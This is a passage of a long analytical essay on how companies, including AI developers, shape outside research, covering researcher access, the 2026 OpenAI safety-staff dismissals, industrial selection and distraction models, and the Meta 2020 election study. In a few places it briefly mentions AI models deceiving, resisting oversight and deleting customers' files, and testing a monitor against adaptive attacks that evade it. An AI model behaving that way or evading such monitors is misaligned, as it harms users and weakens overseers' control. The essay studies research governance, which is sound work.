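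Some of these obstacles remain. *Testing the Black Box* (2026), a paper on chatbots that give health advice, warns that researchers who test them on a large scale through a web browser risk account termination, blocked IP addresses and lawsuits. They could use a company's API instead, but might miss safety features that exist only in the consumer product. Researchers have no reliable way to get permission. The paper analyzes the risks but does not count recent suspensions, so it cannot show whether companies now suspend researchers more or less often than in 2024.

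Established evaluators have gained more since then than individual researchers have. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give independent evaluators access similar to an employee's. By mid-October Anthropic had begun giving this access to a METR team, which will publish the results of its risk assessments. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised OpenAI's choice of partners for its pilot of embedded assessments but argued that the arrangement did not meet Altman's commitment.

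Kalkar and colleagues point out that the company still controls the terms, whether it invites evaluators or pays them. The law is starting to limit that control for audits. From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to undergo annual independent audits of catastrophic risks. This will not give a postdoc with her own research question any new right to access a developer's internal systems.

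### The dismissals at OpenAI

A developer's employees can lose their jobs as well as their access. By 1 October 2026 OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang from its safety staff. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak was the technical point of contact for METR. On 8 October the three published a letter to the company's safety oversight bodies, and OpenAI responded publicly the next day.

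OpenAI said it fired three safety researchers over a "breach of trust". *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (CBS News, 2026) quotes the company's statement that a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". OpenAI denied that the firings had to do with safety concerns or speaking out, according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press story. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company told Forlini it had found a pattern of misconduct but did not disclose specific reasons.

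Korbak, Wang and Balesni dispute this in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, saying they stayed within their jobs and the working norms of the time. They deny leaking information about less easily monitored models to a news site. According to the letter, Balesni, who had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models monitorable, checked with his managers and removed sensitive details before he shared anything. The letter also states that Wang had received access to an executive's email account for recruiting, and that the IT department failed to remove that access when she asked. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she reported it within minutes.

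The argument over METR mainly concerns Korbak. He wrote on social media that OpenAI told him, verbally and without details, that it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he added. Balesni wrote that the company had told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denied doing.

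Forlini notes that OpenAI did not link the firings to communication with METR. However, NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports a company statement that the mishandling of information "went beyond" work with an outside evaluation group. That wording suggests that some of the alleged violations did involve such work. METR declined to comment on the firings.

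The two sides may disagree less about what Korbak did than about which rules applied. Korbak and colleagues describe the investigation as unprecedented and say OpenAI was still developing its internal policies during the work. A message to METR could have been normal practice among the investigators and still have violated a policy as the company's lawyers read it. Without the messages and the policies, nobody outside OpenAI can determine whether the company had a good reason, a pretext or some of each.

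All three were employees, which limits what the case can reveal about hosted researchers. They had access to confidential information, and Wang also had access to an executive's inbox. A fellow who uses only public models has little confidential material to mishandle. None of the three has claimed that OpenAI fired them for proposing a particular study, so the case is not an example of a host rejecting a critical project. A host that wants to get rid of an awkward fellow can also simply let the fellowship end.

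The case shows how much outside research can depend on a few people inside. Evaluators and fellows need someone on staff to explain the systems, find the records and argue for access. If employees conclude that they could lose their jobs over close contact with outsiders, fewer may volunteer, even if OpenAI was entirely right about these three. The researchers fear that this is already happening and that their former colleagues are afraid to speak, though so far the evidence is their own impression. NPR obtained an internal memo in which a research leader agreed with their recommendations and wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns," but the memo does not show whether staff believe this.

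An earlier resignation bears more directly on which research gets done. Wired reported in December 2025 that Tom Cunningham, an economist, had left OpenAI's economic research team after concluding that it had become difficult to publish high-quality work there. Unnamed sources told Wired that the company had grown more reluctant to release research on the economic harm AI might cause. In a parting message to colleagues, Cunningham described a tension between rigorous analysis and acting as an advocacy arm for the company. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, argued in an internal memo that the company should build solutions as well as publish research on hard subjects. That position is reasonable for a company, but it gives researchers who find a problem without a solution less reason to expect they can publish it.

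Similar complaints go back further. In August 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI that April, told Fortune (2024) that only about 16 of some 30 staff working on the safety of highly capable AI remained. He attributed the decline to individuals giving up, not to coordinated action. That October, Fortune (2024) reported that Miles Brundage, who led a policy research team, was one of several people at OpenAI who had faced problems over research they wanted to publish. Another was Helen Toner, a board member whom Altman had criticised for co-authoring a paper that implicitly criticised the company. Most of these accounts come from people who had left, who are more likely than others to be unhappy. They also concern a single company, so they cannot show how staff at Anthropic or Google DeepMind are treated.

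### Projects nobody proposes

Self-censorship leaves no record in a host's files. An applicant who expects a critical idea to count against her can submit a different one, which may also be good. The host may then sincerely report that it has never turned down a critical proposal. Evidence would have to come from the researchers, through anonymous surveys, old drafts, or a comparison of what the same people studied before, during and after their time with a host.

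Longpre and colleagues come closest to documenting a case in AI. They say researchers had an incentive to study less important risks because they were unsure how companies or the research community would react. Someone might study mild attacks on a model instead of offensive or dangerous ones, or text instead of more disturbing images. Researchers who found a serious flaw sometimes told only a few close contacts because they did not know what they could safely publish.

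Those researchers were mostly worried about breaking rules and losing their accounts. A safe harbour would address those worries, but it would not help a fellow who avoids a critical topic in the hope of a job offer.

Surveys on this subject are unreliable, so a better method might be to ask applicants for three research ideas before they read a host's call for applications, and then compare those ideas with what they submit. If applicants dropped critical ideas more often than others, and the difference was smaller for calls from independent funders, that would be reasonable evidence of self-censorship. The comparison with independent funders matters because applicants also drop ideas they realise are impractical.

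### Good reasons to refuse

A host may be right to refuse a critical project. The table shows how four legitimate grounds for refusal apply to the postdoc's plan to attack a developer's real monitor.

| Ground | When it would justify a refusal | How it could hide convenience | What would help to tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | The tests would expose live systems or customers' data | The host rejects a safe copy of the system as well | A review by someone cleared to see the system |
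| Misuse | The published attacks would work against monitors still in use | The host also forbids publishing the overall failure rate | The host's response to a delayed or less detailed paper |
| Duplication | A staff team has already run nearly the same tests | The staff results stay private | The earlier results, or an outsider's confirmation of them |
| Lack of supervisors | Nobody who understands the monitor has time | Supervisors have time for less awkward projects | The number of free places and how the host filled them |

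A host with an honest objection will often accept a modified project. If the objection is security, for example, the postdoc could work in a locked-down environment and leave the attacks there when she goes. If it is misuse, she could publish the failure rate at once and the attacks after engineers have fixed the monitor. Security researchers delay publication in this way, and Longpre and colleagues give 90 days as the usual period for keeping a flaw confidential. A host that rejects every such compromise gives some grounds for suspicion, although a few systems may be too sensitive for any outsider.

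It is hard to judge whether a project should be refused as a duplicate. A second study of the same monitor may waste a fellow's time, but it is also how scientists find out whether the first result was right. If the company's own team ran the first study and never released it, refusing the second leaves the public with no study. The staff member who gives duplication as the reason may be telling the truth and may not realize that the refusal is convenient for the company.

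A shortage of supervisors is probably the most common honest reason for refusing a project, and also the easiest to give. If a host can supervise ten projects and receives 30 good proposals, it has to turn down 20 whatever it thinks of their likely findings. It can truthfully tell every rejected applicant that no supervisor was available, but this doesn't explain why it chose the other ten projects over theirs.

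### What unseen rejections conceal

Counting a host's published papers does not solve the problem. Two hosts might each receive 100 proposals of equal quality and accept 20, including two critical ones.

| | Critical proposals accepted | Other proposals accepted |
|---|---|---|
| First host | 2 of 10 (20%) | 18 of 90 (20%) |
| Second host | 2 of 40 (5%) | 18 of 60 (30%) |

The first host is equally likely to accept critical and uncritical proposals, while the second is six times as likely to accept an uncritical one. They look identical from the outside because each has 20 fellows and two critical projects. Either host could cite its two critical projects as a sign of openness.

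Publishing the number of refusals of each kind would distinguish these two hosts. But real proposals vary in quality and risk, so in practice the numbers would not be enough. Critical projects may need internal access more often than others, and so raise more genuine security problems. The second host could argue that this explains the whole gap, and outsiders would need the proposals, or a trusted reader's assessment of them, to check this.

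Even a complete record of refusals would miss self-censorship. Suppose 30 of the 40 people with critical ideas never apply to the second host because they expect it to refuse them. The host now receives 70 proposals and accepts the same 20. Its acceptance rate is 20% for critical proposals (two of ten) and 30% for the others (18 of 60). The gap shrinks from a factor of six to a factor of 1.5 because 30 critical proposals that the host would have refused were never submitted.

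## How choosing researchers can bias a field when every researcher is honest

A host could bias a field by supporting researchers whose usual methods tend to give answers it likes, even if it published every refusal, welcomed critical proposals and left all findings alone. Philosophers of science call this industrial selection. Nobody has to lie, give in to pressure or change their mind, so a rule against conflicts of interest would not prevent it.

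### The antiarrhythmic drugs

*Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) illustrates the idea with a medical disaster of the 1980s. An arrhythmia, or irregular heartbeat, set off most heart attacks, so cardiologists hoped that drugs to suppress arrhythmias would save lives. Bernard Lown, the Harvard professor who first proposed this, warned in 1979 that the common drugs could make arrhythmias worse, and he thought the vast majority of patients needed no treatment. His group treated only high-risk patients and judged a drug by whether patients taking it died.

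Two other researchers, Morganroth and Winkle, were more enthusiastic. They judged a drug by how well it suppressed arrhythmias, a surrogate endpoint, meaning a measurement that stands in for the outcome patients care about. Such a trial took days or weeks, while a study of deaths took years and cost far more.

Drug companies looking for academic partners approached researchers like Morganroth and Winkle. The companies also organized a conference on how the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) should evaluate the drugs, and arranged for Morganroth to chair it. One speaker argued that measuring deaths was "unreasonably expensive". Another argued that research shouldn't use Lown's system for grading patients by risk. Cardiologists with other views attended, but none spoke on how to measure whether the drugs worked.

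The companies didn't fund researchers with unfavourable views, though they didn't attack them either. Winkle had industry money at first, but the companies cancelled his contracts after he found signs of deadly side effects and began to test the drugs much more rigorously. Researchers who kept to methods that favoured the drugs kept their funding, published a great deal, and went on to write textbooks, organise symposia and sit on FDA panels. By the mid-1980s even researchers without industry money were using arrhythmia suppression as their measure.

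The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) finally compared the drugs with a placebo and counted deaths. Over an average of ten months, 63 of 755 patients on two of the drugs died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo. By then, doctors had widely prescribed such drugs, and Holman and Bruner cite an estimate that the drugs killed tens of thousands of people, and possibly hundreds of thousands.

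Holman and Bruner accept that the researchers had conflicts of interest but don't think these were the main reason the field was misled. Morganroth recommended the same methods in 1986 as he had in 1978, before he worked with industry. Several industry-funded researchers also played leading roles in CAST. Holman and Bruner think three conditions were enough to mislead the field: researchers used different methods, careers depended on output, and companies could choose whom to fund.

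Winkle's case makes the history harder to interpret because other cardiologists could see what had happened to him, and some may have avoided similar work for fear of losing their own contracts. Holman and Bruner built a computer model to show that selection could mislead a field even without this fear. In their model, funding has no effect on what researchers think or how they work.

### A model of industrial selection

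The model, adapted from one by the philosopher Kevin Zollman, contains 20 researchers who want to know which of two options is better. Option A, withholding the drug, succeeds 50% of the time, and option B, giving it, 45%. In every round, each researcher runs trials of the option she currently thinks is better. She then revises her beliefs based on her own results and those of the colleagues she is in contact with, using Bayes's rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence.

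If everyone measured success the same way, the evidence would gradually favour A. But Holman and Bruner give each researcher her own success rates. Her rate for A comes from a normal distribution (a bell curve) centred on 0.5, and her rate for B from one centred on 0.45. Both distributions have the same standard deviation, σ, which measures how much methods differ across the field. The gap between a researcher's rate and the true one is her methodological bias. For example, someone who counts suppressed arrhythmias will record more successes for the drug than someone who counts survivors, even if both do careful work.

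Each round there is also a 2% chance that a randomly chosen researcher leaves and a newcomer takes her place. The newcomer starts with random beliefs but copies the methods of someone already there. The chance that she copies a particular researcher equals that researcher's share of all the trials the remaining researchers run, so productive researchers train more successors.

Next comes the company, which sells B. It funds researcher *i* whenever

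p_i(B) > p(B) + T,

where p_i(B) is the success rate that her methods give for B, p(B) is the true rate of 0.45, and T is a threshold the company sets. If T is 0.03, it funds everyone whose methods put the drug's success rate above 0.48. The table gives the share of researchers who qualify, along with the share whose methods make B look better than A, assuming that a researcher's biases on the two options are independent.

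| Spread of methods (σ) | Methods make B look better than A | Company funds, with T = 0.03 | Expected number funded out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.02% | 0.1% | almost none |
| 0.03 | 12% | 16% | 3 |
| 0.06 | 28% | 31% | 6 |

A company can do little to bias a field where everyone uses nearly the same method, because hardly anyone uses a method it would prefer. But it doesn't have to choose perfectly to have an effect. With σ at 0.03, about 44% of the researchers it funds use methods that make B look better, compared with 12% of the whole field.

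Funding lets a researcher run F extra trials a round. Her colleagues then see more of her data, and newcomers are more likely to copy her. Suppose one researcher has just left and the other 19 each run 75 trials. Without funding, each has a 1 in 19 chance (5.3%) of being the one the newcomer copies. If the company funds one of them with F = 100, her chance rises to 175/1,525, or 11.5%. A newcomer who copies her also copies her success rate for B, so the newcomer passes the company's threshold too and gets the same funding.

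Holman and Bruner ran simulations with industry funding, F, set at 0, 20 and 100. Differences in method made the field less reliable even without a company, because some researchers kept producing evidence for the worse option. Industry money reduced reliability further, and more money reduced it more. The pattern generally held whether researchers shared results with many colleagues or only a few. Researchers in the model never change their methods, and they all follow the evidence as they see it, but that evidence comes increasingly from people whose methods favour the drug.

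### Why rewarding productivity makes the bias worse

Holman and Bruner tested an obvious remedy, which is to add a public funder with no interest in the drug. Their funder, modelled on the US National Science Foundation, supports any researcher who runs more than 75 trials a round. Whether this helps depends on how the funder counts trials.

In this simulation, researchers can initially run between 50 and 100 trials, with all values equally likely, so half of those without industry money pass the public funder's threshold of 75. The company gives the researchers it supports 20 extra trials, so the 90% of them who could run more than 55 on their own pass. The public funder has no preference about methods, but it is almost twice as likely to support a researcher the company has already chosen as one it hasn't.

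Holman and Bruner call this policy meritocratic. Under their alternative, a selective policy, the public funder ignores industry-funded trials, so half of each group qualifies. The table shows how many trials an average researcher runs under each policy if a public grant adds 100 trials, a figure chosen here for illustration.

| Funding | Average trials without industry money | Average trials with industry money | Ratio |
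|---|---|---|---|
| Industry only | 75 | 95 | 1.27 |
| Industry and meritocratic public funder | 125 | 185 | 1.48 |
| Industry and selective public funder | 125 | 145 | 1.16 |

The meritocratic funder increases the advantage that industry gave its favourites, and in the simulations its grants made the field less likely to settle on the better option. The selective funder reduces that advantage, and its simulated grants made the field considerably more reliable. A policy like the meritocratic one may have operated in the real case, since many of the industry-funded heart researchers also held grants from the US National Institutes of Health.

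In practice, a selective funder would have to know which work a company had paid for. Evidence from other fields suggests this would be hard. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 articles on social media in leading journals. Public records showed that 49% had recent ties to technology companies, but readers could link only 20% to industry from the article itself. The funder would also have to ignore some excellent work, which applicants would find unfair.

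*Industrial Limitations on Academic Freedom in Computer Science* (2022) proposes a milder version for universities. Universities would stop treating industry funding as a sign of good performance, and ethical companies would give money to organisations instead of named researchers, so that a grant's prestige would do less to advance any one person's career. A university could make its change without tracing who had paid for each paper.

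### A company that has to learn whom to fund

The company in Holman and Bruner's model knows every researcher's bias from the start. No real company does, and Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto (2023) suspected that this assumption was producing the result. In *Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias*, they built a model in which the company has to find out whom to support by trial and error.

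The simulated field has 100 scientists and runs for 400 cycles. Hypothesis A is true, but the company would profit if scientists rejected it. Each scientist has a fixed probability of concluding that A is true in any study she does. These probabilities are drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of 0.55. In every cycle, the company decides whether to fund each scientist. It becomes more likely to fund a scientist again if her study goes against A, and less likely if her study supports A. It learns nothing about scientists it does not fund. It decides at random half the time, because otherwise it would commit too early to scientists whose first results happened to suit it. Each scientist adds up the published results, along with the random belief she started with, and believes whichever side has more support.

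A company without inside knowledge had a larger effect than Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto had expected. In many runs it prevented the field from ever agreeing on A. When scientists' methods varied enough, it could even lead the field to agree on the false conclusion.

A calculation from the model's settings suggests why the variation matters so much. Suppose the company has worked out which scientists usually conclude against A, but still chooses whom to fund at random half the time. If the standard deviation of the scientists' rates is 0.1, about 51% of the studies it funds will support A, so a slight majority will still reach the true conclusion. If the standard deviation is 0.2, the figure falls to about 46%, and the evidence starts to favour the company.

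The researchers then added a second funder that chooses scientists at random. The field now usually agreed on A, though it took longer than with random funding alone and in some runs never did. The company needed a more varied field to have the same effect as before. On average, studies funded at random support A 55% of the time, compared with 46% for the company's studies. If the random funder pays for as many studies as the company does, the overall figure is about 51%. If it pays for only a tenth as many, the figure is 47%, which still favors the company. In the published simulations both funders could support as many scientists as they liked, so the encouraging result applies to a random funder that can roughly match the company's spending.

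The model also doesn't show that a lottery is better than a merit-based funder, because it doesn't include a merit-based funder. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto recommend more modelling of the drawbacks of lotteries before anyone adopts them, and they note that most real proposals for funding lotteries screen applications for quality before the draw.

One setting in the model is odd. After each study, the company revises its estimate of how valuable it is to fund that scientist:

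new estimate = old estimate + α × (target − old estimate).

The target is the reward from the latest study plus a discounted estimate of future rewards, and α is the learning rate. With a rate between 0 and 1, the new estimate falls between the old one and the target, and the company gradually learns each scientist's record. The paper gives a rate of 1.05, which makes the new estimate overshoot the target. If the old estimate is 10 and the target is 0, the new estimate is −0.5. The company discards nearly everything it knew about the scientist and even corrects slightly in the wrong direction.

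The figure may be a misprint, or the company in the model may really have almost no memory. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto report that the rate seemed to affect only how long the model took to settle, but that they had not explored this fully. A company with a better memory should find favourable scientists more reliably, so the odd setting probably does not exaggerate the danger. Their code is public, so anyone could check this by rerunning it with a rate of, say, 0.1.

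### How far to trust the simulations

A simulation can show that something could happen without showing that it does. Rubin and Šešelja discuss what this means for policy in *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium*. Many rules, such as mandatory conflict-of-interest statements and ethics training, assume that industry money harms science by corrupting researchers. Rubin treats Holman and Bruner's model as a counterexample, because in it a field goes wrong without any corrupt researchers. The model only has to be plausible to show that those rules can't be sufficient.

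Šešelja agrees that simple models can start a discussion about policy but wants them tested against data before anyone relies on them. She compares them with Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which people's preferences about their immediate neighbours are enough to segregate a city. The result holds under many different assumptions, yet real segregation may owe more to institutional racism, which the model leaves out. Similarly, industrial selection could be possible in every field and still matter less than financial pressure in a particular one.

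Holman and Bruner's model also calls for caution because it builds on Zollman's and shares many of its simplifications. *What Kind of Explanations Do We Get from Agent-Based Models* (Šešelja, 2022) reports that later researchers tested Zollman's original findings and found that they held for only a small part of the relevant range of settings. Those tests do not refute Holman and Bruner, since Zollman's findings were about other matters, such as whether scientists can communicate too much.

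Schöppl (2025), in *Industry influencing collective scientific reasoning*, reached a similar conclusion using a less simplified model of how scientists investigate and argue. In one version, industry steers scientists towards experiments that are unlikely to teach them much. In another, it releases only misleading results from private research. Schöppl concludes that industry influence remains a plausible threat even under very optimistic assumptions about the scientists. The steering version resembles a mentor talking a fellow into an easier and less informative test.

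### Accurate research as a distraction

Companies can also mislead people with research that has no methodological bias. In industrial distraction, a company supports accurate work on other causes of a harm, as Coca-Cola did when it funded research on exercise and obesity. O'Connor and Freeborn use a causal model in *Industrial distraction* to show how this can change the beliefs of a perfectly rational reader.

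In the model, sugary drinks and lack of exercise are the two possible causes of a rise in obesity. The reader starts 60% confident that sugary drinks are leading to obesity and 40% confident that lack of exercise is. The paper's results are consistent with a rise in obesity being 10% likely if neither cause is at work, 80% likely if one is, and 90% likely if both are.

When the reader learns that obesity has risen, she becomes more confident in both explanations. Her confidence goes from 60% to 77% for sugary drinks and from 40% to 52% for lack of exercise. She then reads convincing research showing that lack of exercise is a cause. Since this accounts for much of the rise, she has less need of the other explanation, and her confidence that sugary drinks are to blame falls to 63%. Statisticians call this explaining away. She has lost most of the confidence in the sugary drinks explanation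 that she gained from learning about the rise, even though the exercise research didn't examine sugary drinks.

The reader in this example has made no mistake. O'Connor and Freeborn trace the problem to the supply of evidence. The company pays for plenty of good research on exercise and none on its drinks, and picks a cause that the public has not yet thought much about. A reader who sees only the research the company supports underestimates the danger of the drinks, although everything she has read is true. She could reach an accurate view if she saw equally thorough research on both causes.

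The calculation depends on the strong assumptions that the two causes are independent and that there are no others. In reality, people who drink a lot of soda may also exercise less, and O'Connor and Freeborn acknowledge that this would require a more complex model. In a second version of the example, the reader learns that lack of exercise has a stronger effect than she thought. Her estimate of the chance that sugary drinks alone would raise obesity then drops from 80% to 50%. It drops only because O'Connor and Freeborn hold her overall expectation of a rise in obesity fixed. She could just as reasonably keep her view of sugary drinks and expect more obesity.

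O'Connor and Freeborn describe two other kinds of distraction. A company can promote a supposed remedy, as tobacco companies did with filtered cigarettes. It usually has to make false claims to do this, because a remedy that worked would remove the harm. A company can also draw attention to the side effects of a policy it dislikes. For example, oil and gas interests have backed politicians who blame offshore wind turbines for killing whales. This tactic is hard to criticise because scientists do have real concerns about the turbines' effects on whales.

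Selection and distraction often occur together. A company that wants more research on exercise can fund people who already study it, and none of them has to change topic. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (2018) notes that industry can select researchers by the questions they ask as well as by their methods. It adds that selection works better when the company also publicises the favourable results, because selection has produced more of them to choose from.

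### Do hosted fellowships fit the models?

The two simulations are about methods for answering a single question, such as whether a drug saves lives. If they apply to AI safety, they predict outcome bias, meaning skewed answers. Distraction affects which question researchers ask, so it leads to agenda bias. A host could cause either bias without the other.

The choice of test could skew the answer to the postdoc's question about monitors. One researcher might test a monitor against a fixed list of known attacks, while another adjusts each attack after seeing what failed. In a hypothetical example, the monitor catches 95% of the attacks on the list and 60% of the adjusted ones. The fixed list is quick and cheap to use and makes the product look good, much like the surrogate endpoint in the heart trials. A host that preferred researchers who use fixed lists would get more reassuring papers,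 all of them accurate about what was measured.

This assumes, among other things, that a host has different kinds of researcher to choose from. That assumption seems safe, because AI safety researchers use varied methods and disagree about them. In interviews for *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), one expert suspected that the AI safety community was prejudiced against work from traditional academia, while others doubted that research by companies was rigorous and neutral.

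Company support probably also makes researchers more productive or influential. *Collaboration or Corporate Capture?* (2023) cites a 2005 finding that academics with industry funding publish more. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) reports the finding stated in its title. In the social media study by Bak-Coleman and colleagues, papers with industry ties received about twice as much attention as independent ones. None of this proves that the money was responsible. Companies may choose people who would have done well anyway, and papers based on private data may deserve more attention. The effect is easier to believe for fellows, because their computing budgets pay for experiments that most newcomers can't afford.

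The models fit hosted research less well in how methods spread. In Holman and Bruner's model, a company can only make newcomers more likely to copy a favoured researcher, whereas a host employs the mentors and assigns newcomers to them. One mentor may supervise several newcomers in a year, so methods could spread much faster than in the simulations. But many fellows arrive without settled methods and learn them from their mentors. This ordinary training changes how they work, so it isn't the pure selection that the models describe. The models fit better for senior visitors who bring their own methods.

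The most doubtful assumption is that hosts prefer researchers whose methods tend to give favourable results. There is no direct evidence that Anthropic or OpenAI applies anything like the company's threshold, and both say they select for research ability. A developer also has reasons to want bad news early, since an undiscovered flaw in a monitor could let an agent do serious damage. But selection doesn't have to be deliberate. The drug companies may have liked the surrogate endpoint partly because it was cheap. A four-month fellowship similarly favours quick methods, whatever the host thinks of the likely results.

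Quick methods may not favor AI developers, however. A researcher can find one prompt that gets past a safeguard in an afternoon, but showing that a safeguard is reliable can take much longer. If short projects mostly reveal failures, the four-month limit could bias fellows' results against the host. Someone could test this by comparing the methods and answers of hosted and independent researchers who have studied the same questions.

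AI safety also differs from Holman and Bruner's model in how quickly its questions change. In their model, the success rates of A and B stay fixed, so a biased method has hundreds of rounds to take over. Developers replace their AI models every few months, and an answer about last year's monitor may no longer matter. Errors and corrections both have less time to become the consensus. CAST could settle the question about the heart drugs because the drugs stayed the same and independent doctors could prescribe them. A similar test of a company's internal monitor would need the company's permission.

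The simulations are more optimistic than reality in one respect, because they assume everyone publishes everything. Hosts can hold back results, and the unpublished ones are unlikely to be a random sample. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) also describes how technology companies give selected researchers data that few others can get. Journals favor large datasets, so these researchers advance faster and often become editors and reviewers. If former fellows advance in the same way, their preferences will influence the work of people who never had a host.

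The finding about merit-based funding may be the most useful one for AI safety, because it concerns people outside the companies. A charity or university that judges applicants by their publications will tend to favour former fellows, who have had a mentor and a large computing budget. If hosts select for favourable methods, the funder will reinforce that choice with its own money. The selective policy would be harsh on career-changers, whose fellowship papers may be their only ones. The funder could instead compare former fellows mainly with each other and reserve some grants for people who have never had a host.

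Distraction is harder to find in the fellowships than in the soda case. Coca-Cola paid for research on something other than its product, while Anthropic's fellows study dangers of the product Anthropic sells, including how AI models deceive, resist oversight and help attackers. A closer parallel would be a host that responded to its AI agents deleting customers' files by funding research on careless instructions from users. Even if every study were right about the users, readers would have less reason to suspect the agent.

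A more common complaint is that developers prefer to study some dangers of AI over others. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says corporate research concentrates on pre-release work such as alignment and testing, and gives less attention to problems that appear in use, such as bias. O'Connor and Freeborn's calculation does not cover this complaint, because explaining away requires two causes of the same harm. Evidence that a model might deceive its developer is no reason to doubt that it treats some job applicants unfairly. Research on one danger can still crowd out research on the other, but only by using up people, money and public attention. This effect would be smaller if company money brought in researchers who would not otherwise have worked on AI safety.

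## What happened when companies shaped research on their own products

Companies in other industries have supported outside research on their own products for decades, so there is a record to compare with the simulations. The case most like a hosted safety project is a study of Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US presidential election. Academics spent years working with Meta's staff on data that only the company held. An observer attended their meetings and later published his assessment.

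### How Facebook found its academics

In spring 2020, researchers at Facebook (now Meta) were planning a study of how its platforms affected the coming election. They turned to Talia Stroud, a communication professor at the University of Texas at Austin, and Joshua Tucker, a politics professor at New York University. Both already chaired committees at Social Science One, an initiative that arranges partnerships between companies and academics. Its founders had recommended the two, Reissman reports in *Annenberg Faculty and Alumni Lead Efforts To Understand How Facebook and Instagram*. Stroud and Tucker then invited fellow members of Social Science One, nearly all of whom agreed, and chose 15 academics to join them.

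Facebook "did not select the researchers", as it announced, but it had accepted the two people who chose those 15, and they recruited from a group that already had dealings with the company. Michael Wagner, the project's observer, said in an interview with Hendrix (2023), *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, that you could argue the researchers were "pre-vetted by Meta". Some of them, though, had criticised Facebook for years.

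Meta paid for the study, but the academics took no money from the company. They also declined to become temporary employees, as visiting academics usually do, so they had no access to the raw data on individual users. They could check code and watch over a shared screen while Meta's staff ran an analysis, but they could not load the data onto their own computers. They used their universities' resources to pay for research assistants and a public relations firm. Wagner pointed out that researchers in many other countries could not have afforded to work on these terms.

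Facebook promised outside researchers in August 2020 that it would restrict neither "the questions they've asked nor the conclusions they draw". It could review papers before publication and remove confidential or personal information, but it could not reject a paper. Facebook and the researchers also registered their hypotheses and planned analyses in advance, so that readers could check whether any results were missing.

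Meta kept more control over the study designs than over the papers. According to the University of Texas at Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms*, the academics proposed and selected the questions and designs, and Meta could reject a design only on legal, privacy or feasibility grounds. The lead authors, all from outside the company, had the final say over the papers' content.

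### What the experiments tested and found

The main experiments ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020. Users saw an invitation at the top of their feeds, and those who consented answered up to five surveys and shared data on their activity. The researchers changed the feeds of a randomly chosen group and compared that group with users whose feeds they left alone. Iyer (2023) describes the designs in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*. The table gives the Facebook results of the three experiments published in July 2023.

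| Change to the feed | Effect on what people saw or did | Effect on knowledge and attitudes |
|---|---|---|
| Newest posts first, instead of an algorithm's ranking | About a fifth less time on the platform; 15.2% more political content; 68.8% more content from untrustworthy sources | No significant change in polarisation or political knowledge |
| No reshared posts | Share of political news down by more than half; 30.6% less content from untrustworthy sources | Less knowledge of the news; no significant change in polarisation |
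| Fewer posts from politically like-minded sources | About a third less such content | No measurable change on eight measures of political attitudes |

A fourth paper described what 208 million US Facebook users saw, without changing it, and found considerable political segregation. Of the widely shared political news links that fact-checkers had rated false, 97% had more conservative viewers than liberal ones. Meta is unlikely to have welcomed that finding, but it came out with the rest.

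Stroud and Tucker said that changing an algorithm for three months in the experiments had not changed people's politics, but that they did not know why. Three months might have been too short, or the platforms might already have been around for too long. Wagner added that an election campaign is probably the worst time to look for a fall in polarisation.

Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, was less careful in *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media*, where he presented the experiments as further evidence that key features of Meta's platforms do not "alone" cause harmful polarisation. Wagner replied that nobody serious had claimed they did. *Science*, which had published three of the papers, also objected to Clegg's reading, and Wagner thought the objection was justified. Meta had wanted to release the statement before the papers appeared,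 and held it back only after Stroud and Tucker protested. Their contract gave them control over their papers, but Meta could still publish its own interpretation of the results.

### Wagner's verdict

Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, was the project's rapporteur, an observer who reports on how the work was done. Facebook invited him and asked him to publish his assessment. He sat in on 350 online meetings, observed for more than 500 hours in all, and conducted 41 interviews with members of the two research teams. He also read drafts, emails and the project's governing documents.

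He judged the studies rigorous and trustworthy, but wrote that Meta "set the agenda in ways that affected the overall independence of the researchers", as Iyer quotes him, and that the project should not be a model for later collaborations. He called the arrangement "independence by permission", which he considered "not independent at all", according to Times Higher Education's *Is Facebook election project a model for research on big tech?*.

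The agenda-setting he described was mostly undramatic. Early on, some of the academics wanted to design and test new features that might reduce polarisation or help people tell true claims from false ones, but Meta refused. The team could therefore measure the effects of removing parts of Facebook, but could not test whether a better Facebook was possible. If Meta refused on grounds of feasibility, the agreed terms allowed it to do so. The refusal is still hard to reconcile with a promise not to restrict the questions, and a finding that a simple change would make the platform less divisive might have been the most awkward result for Meta.

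The academics also had limited access to data. One team wanted data on who followed whom, but Meta would not provide it for individual users. After *Science* had accepted the paper, an academic said it would have been nice to have this data. A Meta researcher replied that it would have been possible, since another team on the project was using a different kind of network data. Wagner could not tell whether this was a misunderstanding. Former employees had told him that Meta's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer information. He did see them offer advice freely on research methods.

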